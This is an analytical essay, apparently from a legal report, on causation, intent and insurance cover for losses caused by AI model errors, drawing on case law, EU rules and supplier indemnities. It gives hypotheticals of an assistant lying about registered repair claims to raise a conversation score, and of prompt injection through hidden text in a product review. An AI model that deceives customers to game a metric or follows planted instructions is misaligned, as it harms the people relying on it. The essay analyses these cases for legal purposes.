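The fire would not have happened without both the faulty wiring and the false reply. The leading English authority on losses with several causes is the UK Supreme Court's decision in *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), a test case about businesses that closed during the COVID-19 pandemic. Many of their policies covered losses from a notifiable disease within a certain distance of the premises, typically 25 miles. Insurers argued that local cases of the disease had not caused the losses, because the government would have imposed the same restrictions without them.

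The court rejected this argument and held that every case in the country by the date of a restriction was an equally effective proximate cause of it, so a business needed only one case within its radius. The judgment compares this to twenty people pushing a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough. No single person's push was necessary or sufficient, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody caused the fall.

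Suppose a regulator orders the retailer to switch off its assistant after 600 wrong answers, and the retailer's policy covers lost sales caused by wrong answers to British customers. Only 40 of the answers went to British customers, and the regulator would have acted without them. A court following Arch could still find that the 40 were a proximate cause of the lost sales. But the Supreme Court was interpreting disease clauses there, and different wording could lead to a different result.

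When a policy covers one cause of a loss, the payout can depend on whether it excludes the other cause or merely does not mention it. Under the English rule, as Fenchurch Law summarises it, the policy pays in full if one proximate cause is insured and another is simply uninsured, but pays nothing if another is excluded. If the wiring and the false reply were about equally important, a policy that covers the wiring and does not mention AI would pay the whole $40,000, while the same policy with an AI exclusion would pay nothing.

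The rule against the policyholder comes from a case in which a company called Wayne Tank installed equipment for handling hot wax in a plasticine factory. The equipment was dangerously unsuitable, one of its employees left it running overnight without testing it, and the factory burned down. Wayne Tank's policy covered its employee's carelessness but excluded damage caused by the condition of the goods it supplied, and the Court of Appeal held that the insurer did not have to pay.

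In 2023 the Court of Appeal applied the principle to a bomb dropped on Exeter in 1942. Disposal experts had to detonate it in 2021, and the blast damaged university buildings. The university's policy excluded losses from war. The court treated the dropping of the bomb and its detonation as concurrent causes of the damage, so the exclusion applied, even though nearly eighty years and a deliberate human decision came between the bombing and the damage. Similarly, an employee's quick approval of a draft would probably not stop the assistant from counting as a cause of the fire.

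Fenchurch Law points out that English courts used to be reluctant to find more than one proximate cause, and that Arch may make such findings more common. That would help policyholders when the other causes are uninsured but not excluded, and hurt those whose policies have an AI exclusion.

California has taken the opposite approach to liability insurance. In State Farm v. Partridge (1973), a man filed down his pistol's trigger mechanism to make the gun fire more easily, then drove over rough ground while hunting rabbits. The gun went off and injured his passenger. His home insurance policy excluded injuries arising out of the use of a vehicle, but the California Supreme Court held that the policy covered the accident because the altered trigger was an independent cause.

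The retailer would use the same argument. American law can make a shop liable for selling a defective heater regardless of what its assistant wrote. Some American exclusions apply "regardless of any other cause", which is meant to block this argument. The Insurance Services Office's product liability form has no such wording.

### When the error rate has to double

Sometimes nobody can tell whether a failure caused a particular loss, even though it clearly caused many losses. Suppose the assistant normally gives wrong answers in 5 per cent of refund conversations, and a careless update raises this to 15 per cent. In 10,000 conversations, 1,500 customers get a wrong answer instead of 500. Each of the 1,500 loses $120 and sues the developer over the update.

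At least 1,000 of the 1,500 errors are excess, meaning that they would not have happened without the update. If a claimant has no other evidence, the chance that the update caused her error is

> (15 − 5) / 15 = 67 per cent

That meets the civil standard of "more likely than not", so every claimant may win. The developer would then pay $180,000, although the update may have caused only $120,000 of the losses.

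If the rate rises only to 9 per cent, there are 900 errors, of which 400 are excess. The chance that the update caused a given claimant's error is then 4 in 9, or 44 per cent. Every claimant may lose, although the update caused at least $48,000 of harm.

On this test, a claimant wins only if the error rate has more than doubled. The developer pays nothing if the rate is exactly 10 per cent, but at 10.1 per cent it pays all 1,010 claimants a total of $121,200. The test also favours developers whose systems were worse to begin with. An update that raises the error rate from 5 to 9 per cent adds 400 errors, and the developer pays nothing. An update that raises it from 1 to 2.1 per cent adds only 110 errors, but the developer pays for all 210.

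American courts have used similar reasoning in drug cases. In 1995, a federal appeals court considering claims that Bendectin caused birth defects looked for evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk.

The calculation assumes that both error rates are accurate, that customers asked the same kinds of question before and after the update, and that the claimants are typical of everyone who got a wrong answer. The 44 per cent figure also assumes that the update corrected none of the old errors. If it corrected 51 of the original 500, then 449 remain and 451 of the 900 are new. The chance that the update caused a given claimant's wrong answer then rises to just over 50 per cent, so correcting the old errors would make the developer liable to every claimant.

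A court or contract could instead award each claimant a share of her loss equal to the probability that the update caused it. At an error rate of 15 per cent, each would get $80, for a total of $120,000. At 9 per cent, each would get $53.33, for a total of $48,000. The developer would pay for the minimum harm it caused, but some of the money would go to people the update had not harmed, leaving too little for those it had.

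This matters less when the retailer bears all the losses itself, because its contract can set one payment for all the excess errors, as in the fraud-detection example.

### What logs and reruns can prove

The developer could test a claimant's own question on both versions of the assistant. Suppose an expert asks Maria's question 100 times on each version, and the old version gets it wrong twice and the new one 60 times. If the update corrected none of the old version's errors, 58 of the 60 errors would not have happened without it, so it very probably caused the error Maria received. For David's question, the old version gets it wrong 50 times and the new one 60 times. On the same assumption, only 10 of the 60 errors are due to the update, so it probably did not cause his. Maria should therefore win and David should lose, although both claims would have had the same result if judged on overall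 error rates.

The test still does not show what the old version would have told Maria that day. Its words were selected partly at random, so there may be no single answer it would have given. If the random numbers were recorded, an expert can sometimes use them to reproduce the new version's answer. Running the old version with the same numbers would not establish what it would have told her, because a different model would turn them into different words. Even without random selection, answers can vary with how a server groups requests for processing.

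Experiments are more useful for testing whether something in the assistant's surroundings led to an error. Suppose the assistant had read an outdated recall page before drafting its reply to the heater customer. An expert could rerun her question with that page and with a corrected one. If the assistant gives the false answer in 90 of 100 runs with the old page and in 1 of 100 with the corrected page, the old page was almost certainly a but-for cause. The retailer would then struggle to blame the developer, because the retailer wrote the page.

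A complete log can show the exact draft, the model version, the pages the assistant retrieved, and that the employee approved the reply four seconds after opening it. But only witnesses can say whether the customer read the reply carefully, whether she would have unplugged the heater if she had known the truth, and whether the employee would have made the same mistake without a draft. The customer also has an obvious reason to remember the reply as decisive.

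The parties should agree in advance on who keeps the logs and for how long. A contract could also provide that, if a party loses logs it should have kept, the arbitrator will assume the logs supported the other side's case.

### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's answer

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published its final statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, in July 2026. The statement, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers harm that nobody intended to cause. It does not bind courts, but judges are likely to consider it.

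The taskforce concludes that existing English law can deal with AI, including its causation problems. It says that AI may be opaque, but that the resulting difficulties are "neither more severe nor different in kind" than those in other fields (quoted in Mishcon de Reya, *AI and liability*, 2026). The but-for test normally applies. Where the reason for an output is unclear, the taskforce expects experts to examine the prompts and test different scenarios (Mills & Reeve, *FutureProof*, 2026).

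English law also has exceptions for when the but-for test fails, including one for several wrongdoers who materially contribute to the same damage. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run by people and one by AI, that negligently discharge equal amounts into a river and together push pollution over a threshold. The exception matters most when there are more polluters than needed to cross the threshold, as with the people pushing the bus. It does not fit the refund errors well, because each customer was harmed by a single wrong answer rather than an accumulation of them.

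The other exception comes from Fairchild, in which workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after several employers exposed them to asbestos. Scientists could not identify which exposure was responsible, so the House of Lords accepted proof that an employer had materially increased the risk. Mills & Reeve report that the taskforce sees no reason why courts could not extend this approach to AI.

If they did, customers could win even when errors rose only from 5 to 9 per cent, though they might not recover everything. In Barker v Corus (2006), the House of Lords limited each defendant in a Fairchild case to its share of the risk, which here would suggest about $53 per customer. Parliament reversed that decision for mesothelioma but not for other harms. But English courts have kept the Fairchild exception narrow and may not want to extend it to lost refunds.

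In the heater fire, under the taskforce's analysis, the employee's approval matters more to the customer than it may to the insurer. An employer cannot be vicariously liable for an AI system, because the system is not a legal person. But as Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the employer can be liable for an employee who uses AI negligently. The customer could therefore sue over the careless approval without proving anything about the model. If she had ignored a recall letter, a court could reduce her damages for contributory negligence.

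If no employee were involved, attention would shift to the developer. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input.

### The EU's presumptions

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will make some of these claims easier for European consumers to prove, because it makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence and counts software as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December to write it into national law, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

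The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive makes this easier. If she presents a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a relevant mandatory safety rule or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

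Once a claimant has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. If technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, she needs to show only that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 EU ruling that courts could treat a pacemaker as defective if it belonged to a group with an abnormally high failure rate, without proof that the individual device was faulty. An error rate of 15 per cent might similarly help to show that an AI assistant is defective, if its errors are dangerous, but it would not prove that the defect caused a particular customer's loss.

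If the heater fire happened in the EU, the customer could rely on the directive against the heater's manufacturer, but a claim against the assistant's developer would be harder. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that printing bad health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The new directive's preamble also says that information is not a product. The developer would argue that the false reply was information, and the customer would argue that the software producing it was defective.

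If she won that argument, the employee's approval would not reduce the developer's liability to her, because the directive does not allow a reduction for a third party's act. The developer also could not use a contract to limit what it owed her, although it could try to recover money from others who were liable.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial losses, and businesses cannot claim for their own losses. The retailer therefore could not use it to recover its wrongful refunds, nor could a customer use it to recover $120 lost because the assistant misstated the returns policy. ActuIA makes the same point about JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear losses from their AI agents.

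The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have presumed a causal link in some negligence claims, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough. For now, people who lose only money must rely on national law or their contracts.

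## Intent and knowledge

Even when everyone agrees on what caused a loss, payment may depend on what someone intended or knew. Insurance policies commonly exclude harm the policyholder meant to cause, and a supplier's indemnity may lapse if the customer should have noticed the problem. With an AI assistant, the relevant intent or knowledge could be that of the insured company, one of its employees, the developer, the user or, in some people's view, the assistant itself.

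Suppose the developer tunes the retailer's assistant every week to raise one score, the share of conversations that end without the customer asking for a person. Although nobody at either company wants it to mislead customers, the assistant starts telling those with broken coffee machines that it has registered their repair claims with the manufacturer, which it cannot do. The customers leave satisfied and find out only after the manufacturer's deadline has passed. Over five months, 1,000 customers each lose a repair worth $120, and they sue the retailer for $120,000.

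### Whose intention an exclusion refers to

The Insurance Services Office's standard general liability form excludes injury and property damage "expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured". Harm is intended if the insured wanted it, and expected if the insured was practically certain it would follow, even without wanting it. Many American courts consider what the insured actually intended or expected, while others consider what a reasonable person would have expected.

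The coffee machine customers lost only money, so their claim would probably fall under the retailer's technology errors and omissions policy. Such policies usually exclude dishonest, fraudulent or malicious acts by an insured, often only after a court has finally decided that an insured committed one. The insureds are normally the company, its directors and its staff. A clerk who invented repair claims would be dishonest, but the assistant is not an insured, so the exclusion should not apply.

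In Liberty Surplus v. Ledesma & Meyer (2018), a construction company's employee had sexually abused a student at a school where the company was working. The California Supreme Court held that the injury could still be an accident from the company's point of view if the company's fault was careless hiring or supervision. The retailer could similarly argue that its fault was careless supervision of the assistant.

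Some exclusions expressly name employees. In Burnett v International Insurance Company of Hanover (2021), a doorman had killed a customer with a neck hold, and his employer's policy excluded "deliberate acts" by any employee. The UK Supreme Court read the phrase as acts meant to cause injury, and held that recklessness was not enough. The doorman had meant to restrain the customer, so the policy covered the claim.

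To exclude the assistant's lies, an insurer would need to add wording such as "acts of an AI system that would be dishonest if a person committed them". California's SB 53 similarly refers to AI conduct that would be murder or theft if a human committed it. The insurer's exclusion would leave the retailer without cover for conduct it neither wanted nor knew about, which is much of what it buys liability insurance to cover.

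The retailer's knowledge can change while the assistant keeps running. Suppose the false replies affect 200 customers a month from January to May. At the end of March an analyst emails a manager that the assistant is inventing repair claims, but the manager leaves it running because the score looks good. The insurer has a reasonable argument against paying for the 400 customers affected in April and May, whose losses total $48,000. Many policies count only senior managers' knowledge, so the parties might argue about whether this manager was senior enough. They have a dated email and an organisation chart as evidence, so that question is easier to settle than what the assistant intended.

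If the developer's engineers had noticed the lies and kept quiet, the developer's own cover would be at risk, but not the retailer's, unless the retailer's policy also named suppliers. Chubb expects a related dispute over false claims in AI-written marketing, where the parties may disagree about whether the company misrepresented something or deliberately deceived people.

### The programmer's mind in Quoine v. B2C2

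A leading case on knowledge and automated contracts involved Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and B2C2, which traded on it by algorithm. In April 2017, a fault in Quoine's systems cut off outside price data. B2C2's program then used the fallback price its programmer had set for data shortages, 10 bitcoin for one ether, which was about 250 times the market rate. Quoine's platform was automatically closing some other customers' positions and bought ether at that price on their behalf. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

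Quoine argued that the other customers had traded by mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known and behaved unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 was aware of the trades as they happened.

In 2020 a majority of the Court of Appeal decided that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. Quoine had to show that the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept such a price, and that he meant to take advantage of this. The majority found that he had no such knowledge. It also thought that the customers were mistaken about how the platform would work, not about the terms of the trades. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

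Lord Mance, a retired British judge sitting on the court, dissented. In his view, the law should allow the trades to be undone because an honest and reasonable trader who learned of them would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong with the computers.

Suppose the retailer tells its AI purchasing agent to "buy coats at the lowest price". A supplier's website lists a $90 coat at 90 cents, and the agent orders 1,000 for $900. On the majority's approach, the retailer probably keeps the bargain, because nobody who built or instructed the agent was thinking about misplaced decimal points. On Lord Mance's approach, the supplier can cancel, because any sensible buyer would see the error.

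The majority's approach gives traders more certainty, but it also favours programmers who never thought about what could go wrong. It depends on someone honestly remembering what he was thinking months earlier, whereas Lord Mance's test mainly requires comparing prices. The approach is even harder to apply to a language model such as the purchasing agent, because nobody wrote its response to a 90-cent coat. The trial judge in Quoine stressed that the programs in that case were deterministic, meaning that they did only what their programmers had written.

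### Intention without consciousness

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention in a way that can apply to machines. The definition uses a causal model, the probabilities the agent assigns to events, and a utility function, which scores how good each outcome is for the agent. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have had no reason to act as it did had that outcome been guaranteed anyway.

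Write *a* for what the agent did, *a*′ for an alternative and *U* for utility. The agent acted in order to affect an outcome *O* if, for some alternative,

> expected *U*(*a*) ≤ expected *U*(*a*′), with *O* fixed as it would have been under *a*

The agent must also regard the outcome as possible and prefer it to the other ways *O* could have turned out.

Suppose the assistant earns one point when a customer leaves without asking for a person, and loses one point when a reviewer catches a false statement, which happens to 5 per cent of them. After the false reply about repair claims, 90 per cent of customers leave without asking for a person, so the reply scores an average of 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 points. After an honest reply that gives the manufacturer's telephone number, only 60 per cent do, so it scores an average of 0.60. The table is based on the assumption that customers leave because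 they believe the claim is registered.

| Outcome guaranteed whichever reply the assistant gives | False reply | Honest reply | Did the assistant intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.60 | |
| Customer leaves as often as after the false reply | 0.85 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Customer believes the claim is registered | 0.85 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Customer misses the deadline and loses $120 | 0.85 | 0.60 | No |

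By this definition, the assistant intended to mislead the customers but did not intend them to lose money. If an exclusion counted the machine's intentions, the result would depend on whether it excluded dishonest acts or intended harm. An exclusion for expected harm would need a further test, because the definition does not cover side effects that the agent could foresee but that did not serve its goals.

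Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also require the set of outcomes to be as small as possible. Otherwise, an insurer could bundle "the customer leaves" with "the customer loses $120" and show that the assistant intended the pair.

A court would struggle to fill in the table. The developer knows which score it used in training, but a model trained on a score does not necessarily pursue it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar definition and a more practical method for inferring the intentions of AI systems, including language models, from their behaviour.

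An expert could rerun 1,000 of the logged conversations, both unchanged and with an added notice that the chat will close after the next message, whatever the assistant writes. If the false reply appeared in 80 per cent of the unchanged reruns but only 10 per cent of those with the notice, that would be good evidence that the assistant was lying to end conversations.

If the rate stayed at 80 per cent, the result would be harder to interpret. The model might not have believed the notice, much as Claude Mythos 5 dismissed signs that its targets were real. Or training might have turned the lie into a habit that no longer depended on the lie's effect. In that case the assistant would not have intended to mislead anyone when it wrote the reply, even though it would have acquired the habit because lying raised its score. The expert would also need the same model version and somebody to pay for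 the work.

So a court could sometimes verify this kind of intention, at a price, but it would rarely need to. The parties can say in the contract whose mind counts:

> In any exclusion for intended, expected or dishonest acts, only the intentions and knowledge of the insured's directors and senior managers count. An AI system's outputs and internal workings are not evidence of either unless one of those people knew of them.

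### What the copyright indemnities cover

AI model suppliers promise to cover some of their business customers' losses, mainly those from copyright lawsuits. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) extend its indemnity to third-party claims that a customer's use or distribution of an output infringes intellectual property rights. Microsoft makes similar promises, as do Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and an undated sample of Google's wording in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*.

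The trigger is easy to prove because it is a third party's claim. If a photographer sues the developer over a picture the model generated, the developer can send the supplier the complaint without first showing that the picture infringed anything. Most disputes would be about the exceptions, which differ from one supplier to another.

| Supplier | Knowledge that removes cover | Safeguards | Edited output |
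|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The customer or its end users "knew or should have known" that the output infringed or was likely to | Customer and end users must use the relevant citation, filtering and safety features | Not covered |
| Microsoft | The customer knows or should know that its use is likely to infringe | Customer must not disable or evade them, and must add others to configurable products | No separate exception in the copyright commitment |
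| Google, in Law Insider's sample | The customer knew or should have known that the output was likely infringing | Customer must not disregard or disable them | Not covered |
| Anthropic | The customer knows or reasonably should know that its use infringes | None listed in the indemnity | Not covered to the extent that the claim arises from the edits |

The phrase "to the extent" can greatly change how much a supplier owes. Suppose a company buys directly from the supplier, and its copywriter adds two sentences to an AI-written product description. A rival wins $50,000, of which $20,000 is for the added sentences. Under Anthropic's wording, which uses "to the extent", the supplier would still owe $30,000. Under OpenAI's, which removes the indemnity "where" somebody modified the output, the supplier could argue that it owes nothing.

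OpenAI joins its six exceptions with "and", so a customer could argue that the indemnity lapses only if all six apply. A court would probably reject the argument, because that reading would make the exceptions almost useless. Under Anthropic's terms, neither party counts as the drafter, which is meant to prevent a court from reading ambiguities against the company that wrote them. Its customers would therefore find it harder to benefit from unclear wording.

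Several kinds of claim fall outside the indemnities. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic all exclude trademark claims over the use of outputs in trade, which a retailer might well face. Features still in testing are often excluded too. Google (2026) gives no indemnity for them in its Workspace office software and generally limits its liability to $25,000 at most. An archived April list from Google Cloud (2026) covers only generally available versions of named models. The software company IPsoft excludes all infringement by outputs from its indemnity.

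### "Knew or should have known"

"Should have known" can apply to a customer who never thought about the matter, because a court would compare what the customer did with what a careful customer would have noticed. Google's announcement of its indemnity, *Shared fate* (Suggs and Venables, 2023), set a more generous test, under which the indemnity would apply if the customer "didn't try to intentionally create or use generated output to infringe". A careless customer would pass that test but could fail the "should have known" test in the contract sample.

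American copyright law allows courts to award up to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Evidence that the customer knew it was copying matters most in the most expensive cases, because it raises the damages and helps the supplier escape the indemnity.

OpenAI's exception also covers what the customer's end users know. If the developer builds the retailer's assistant on an OpenAI model, shoppers may count as end users. The developer could therefore lose its indemnity if a shopper gets the assistant to write out a song she knows is under copyright, even if nobody at the developer or the retailer saw the conversation.

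If the assistant publishes product descriptions that no employee reads, it is unclear what the retailer should have known. The model may have memorised the copied text during training, but a court would probably not treat that as the retailer's knowledge. It would more likely consider whether reasonable care required the retailer to have somebody check the descriptions.

Required safeguards are easier to verify. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* apply to products whose safety settings the customer can change, such as Azure OpenAI. The customer must instruct the model to avoid copyright infringement and must test its own product for copied material. For open-ended writing on Azure OpenAI, it must also turn on a filter that blocks protected text and another that blocks attempts to bypass the model's rules. A customer that makes a claim must prove that it did all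 this.

Some of these rules depend on a log entry instead of what the customer knew. Azure customers can let text appear before the filter has finished checking it. If the filter later flags the text as protected, Microsoft will not cover it, even if nobody read the warning. The testing requirement could also count against the customer, who must keep its test report and submit it with a claim. A report that records frequent copying is evidence that the customer should have known.

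### Why wrong answers stay with the customer

None of these indemnities would help with the coffee machine claims. Anthropic disclaims any promise that outputs are accurate, and requires customers to warn their users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. Google warns Workspace customers that output may be inaccurate. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement makes the customer solely responsible for evaluating accuracy. OpenAI does warrant in that agreement that the service will materially match its documentation, but this warranty would help only if the documentation promised correct answers.

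Suppliers have good commercial reasons for distinguishing between copyright claims and wrong answers. They have some control over copyright claims because they chose the training data and can build filters against copying. Such claims are also rare for any one customer. Wrong answers happen every month and depend heavily on the customer's documents and instructions. If a supplier repaid the 400 wrongful refunds from the earlier example, it would owe $48,000 for a month in which the retailer might have paid $8,000 for the model.

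Some indemnities for wrong answers instead require the customer to protect the AI provider. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the customer must indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to the customer's applications. If the coffee machine customers also sued OpenAI, the developer might have to pay OpenAI's costs. Microsoft requires customers to indemnify it for any "High-Risk Use", which includes uses where an error could cause physical damage. An assistant that advises people about recalled heaters might qualify. The indemnity applies even to claims that Microsoft was negligent. OpenAI also makes the customer responsible for the actions of its Dots, which are agents that can make purchases for their users.

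### An indemnity the developer cannot insure

The retailer could instead ask its developer to bear all claims over the assistant's answers. The developer might agree to this to win the contract, assuming that its insurer would pay. But liability policies commonly exclude contractual liability, so, as with performance guarantees, the insurer would cover only what the developer would have owed without the promise. Insurers exclude this liability because they can estimate the cost of ordinary carelessness, but not of every promise a salesperson might make.

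Suppose customers win $300,000 from the retailer, and the developer's indemnity covers all of it. Without the indemnity, the developer would have owed $90,000 for its own negligence. Ignoring any deductible, its insurer pays that $90,000, and the developer must pay the other $210,000 itself. If the developer has only $100,000, the retailer recovers $190,000 of the $300,000 it was promised.

Two Texas Supreme Court decisions show how the wording of a promise affects cover. In Gilbert Texas Construction v. Underwriters at Lloyd's (2010), the exclusion applied because the contractor had promised to repair damage to neighbouring property, which went beyond its ordinary legal duties. In Ewing Construction v. Amerisure (2014), the exclusion did not apply because the contractor's promise to build tennis courts in a "good and workmanlike manner" added nothing to its ordinary duty of care. An AI developer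 that promises reasonable care is therefore more likely to be covered than one that promises correct answers, though the second promise is worth more to the retailer.

Armilla AI's *Protecting AI Pioneers with Affirmative Insurance* states that this exclusion typically applies to AI indemnities under technology policies, but a developer should check its own policy. The retailer should ask for written confirmation from the developer's insurer that the policy covers this indemnity, because a certificate for $5 million of cover would not show the exclusion.

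The suppliers' copyright indemnities can create the same problem. They protect the suppliers' direct customer, the developer. If the developer promises to indemnify the retailer against every copyright claim, the developer bears the cost of any claims that the suppliers' indemnities exclude.

### When the error is an attack

Now suppose the false replies come from a planted product review rather than from the assistant's score. The assistant reads reviews before it answers, and a rival manufacturer has posted one with hidden instructions in white text on a white background. They direct AI systems to tell owners of the coffee machine that their repair claims are already registered. The assistant follows these instructions, a failure known as prompt injection. The same 1,000 customers read the same false sentence and again lose $120,000.

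The claim may now fall under a different policy. When the assistant lied to raise its score, the retailer would have claimed on its errors and omissions policy, but Chubb would expect a cyber policy to respond first if a prompt injection made a chatbot reveal customers' data. The coffee machine replies were bad advice caused by an attack, so the claim could fall under either policy. If the deductible is $10,000 on the errors and omissions policy and $50,000 on the cyber policy, the retailer would receive $110,000 under the errors and omissions policy or $70,000 under the cyber policy.

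It might also receive nothing. The cyber insurer could say that no data leaked and nobody broke into a system, since the rival used the ordinary review form. The errors and omissions insurer could rely on a cyberattack exclusion, if its policy has one.

If the hidden text had made the assistant send refunds to a thief's card, the retailer might claim on its crime policy. Chubb expects disputes over whether a payment that an AI tool sends to the wrong person is "fraud" or "error", and notes that many crime policies do not cover pure error. Cover for payments induced by deception may also require that the thief deceived an employee, and standard American crime forms define employees as natural persons. In English criminal law, the Fraud Act 2006 provides that a person can make a false representation to a machine, but an insurer can still use a narrower definition in its policy.

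A log of what the assistant read would show that the instruction came from a review, but not who wrote the review or why. The author might have been a researcher running a test or a teenager playing a joke. The retailer can depend less on the author's motives by defining an attack as "an instruction from a source not authorised to instruct the assistant, which the assistant followed". It could also ask both insurers to agree that one will pay first and that they will settle the split later. Chubb recommends that buyers have their broker work through at least three AI scenarios and show how every policy would respond to each.

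## Foreseeability and chance

When a wrong answer leads to a claim, the retailer's developer and insurer can both reply that everybody knew the assistant would sometimes be wrong. This is true, but it could mean that this kind of failure was foreseeable, that this particular loss was not a matter of chance, or that the retailer already knew about the loss when it bought its insurance. Foreseeability mainly affects how much a party owes for breaking a contract, while chance and prior knowledge affect whether an insurer has to pay at all.

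### The miller's broken shaft

The usual starting point for contract damages is *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an 1854 judgment of the English Court of Exchequer that American courts also follow. A crankshaft broke at a mill in Gloucester, and the owners sent it by carrier to Greenwich as the pattern for a new one. The carrier delivered it late, so the mill stood idle for several extra days, and the owners sued for their lost profits.

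The court held that damages cover losses that arise from the breach in the usual course of things, and other losses only if both parties could reasonably have expected them as a probable result when they made the contract. A mill might have a spare shaft, so a carrier would not ordinarily expect the late delivery of a shaft to stop the mill. The court ordered a new trial because the mill's owners had not told the carrier about their special circumstances.

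The case report records that the owners' servant told the carrier's clerk the mill had stopped. The court left this out of its judgment and treated the carrier as knowing only that the item was a broken mill shaft and that its customers were the millers. A customer with an unusual amount at stake should therefore put a warning about it in the contract.

Suppose the developer breaks its warranty and the assistant issues the 400 wrongful refunds from the earlier example. The resulting $48,000 loss is an ordinary one for a refund assistant. Suppose the assistant also wrongly tells a hotel chain that the retailer cannot supply 2,000 coats by December, and the chain cancels an order that would have earned the retailer $200,000 in profit. The retailer probably cannot recover that profit if the developer never knew that trade customers would use the assistant. An English court made a similar distinction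 in 1949, in a case about a laundry whose boiler arrived five months late. The laundry could recover its ordinary lost profits, but not the exceptional profits from government contracts the seller knew nothing about.

The scale of a loss matters less than its type. In a 1970s case, a badly installed hopper let pig feed go mouldy, and 254 pigs died. Most of the judges thought it enough that the type of loss was a likely result of the breach. A developer that could foresee 400 wrongful refunds would therefore struggle to argue that 100,000 were too remote, so a cap on its liability would protect it better.

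Many technology contracts also exclude "indirect or consequential loss". English courts have traditionally taken this to mean the less usual losses in *Hadley*, though some recent decisions have questioned that reading. American courts differ on which losses the phrase covers. On the traditional English reading, the exclusion would bar recovery of the $200,000, even if the retailer had warned the developer about the hotel chain, but not of the $48,000. The parties can avoid this dispute by listing wrongful refunds as a direct loss.

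### Chance, and losses the policyholder already knows about

Foreseeability helps the claimant in a claim for breach of contract, but in an insurance claim it is usually the insurer who argues that the loss was foreseeable. The insurer does so because insurance requires fortuity, meaning that the loss must be a matter of chance from the policyholder's point of view.

A related rule bars cover for known losses. The ALI Adviser's *Known Loss Doctrine Liability Insurance* gives the example of a homeowner who calls his agent to buy flood insurance while water from a burst pipe rises around his ankles. Few people would expect the insurer to pay, but the case is harder if the homeowner knew only that his pipes were old.

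In New York, the known loss doctrine bars cover only if the policyholder knew of the loss itself, not merely the risk, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The unknown of known losses*. Illinois courts are stricter and can bar cover if the policyholder had reason to know of a "substantial probability" of loss. PropertyCasualty360's *Policyholders Beware the Known Loss Doctrine* (2014) compares two companies, one in Pennsylvania and one in California, that faced potential liability under the same federal pollution law. The courts reached opposite results.

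The closest precedent for a company that keeps using an imperfect AI system may be the Second Circuit's *City of Johnstown, New York v. Bankers Standard Insurance Company* (1989). The city had run a landfill since 1947. A federal agency warned the city in 1977 of a possible environmental hazard, and a state agency wrote in 1978 that the landfill was the most likely source of polluted groundwater. The city kept the landfill open and later bought liability insurance. When the state sued over the pollution, the insurers refused to defend the city.

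The federal appeals court, applying New York law, sided with the city. It held that neither a warning nor a decision to take a calculated risk is enough to make damage "expected". Cover would be barred if the city had intended the damage or known that it would flow "directly and immediately" from its actions. The court observed that a broad reading of "expected" could leave almost nothing insured, since people buy insurance against mishaps they can imagine.

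The decision concerned only the duty to defend the city, not the duty to pay any judgment against it. The court acknowledged in a footnote that another New York court had recently used a broader test, under which damage counts as expected if the policyholder should have known it was substantially probable.

The California Supreme Court also sided with the policyholder in *Montrose Chemical Corp. v. Admiral Ins. Co* (1995). Six weeks before its policy began, a pesticide maker received a letter from the Environmental Protection Agency naming it as potentially responsible for cleaning up a waste site. The court held that the risk was insurable because the company's liability remained uncertain. IRMI's *The 1999 CGL Insuring Agreement* describes the escape of waste as a known event but not yet a known loss.

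Insurers responded by rewriting the standard American general liability form to exclude injury or damage that the policyholder knew about before the policy began. Professional and technology policies often go further and exclude claims arising from circumstances that the policyholder could reasonably have expected to lead to a claim. Telling the insurer about a known problem may not preserve coverage. Claims Journal (2014) reports an Indiana case in which a written exclusion for known claims applied instead of the general doctrine, so the insurer's own knowledge of the contamination did not matter.

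The table applies the three questions to a retailer whose policy begins on 1 January.

| What happens | Foreseeable kind of failure? | Matter of chance for the retailer? | Known before the policy began? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer gets a random wrong answer in March | Yes | Yes | No |
| A returns rule has been wrong since December, and nobody notices until March | Yes | Yes | No |
| A manager learns of the wrong rule in December and leaves it in use | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
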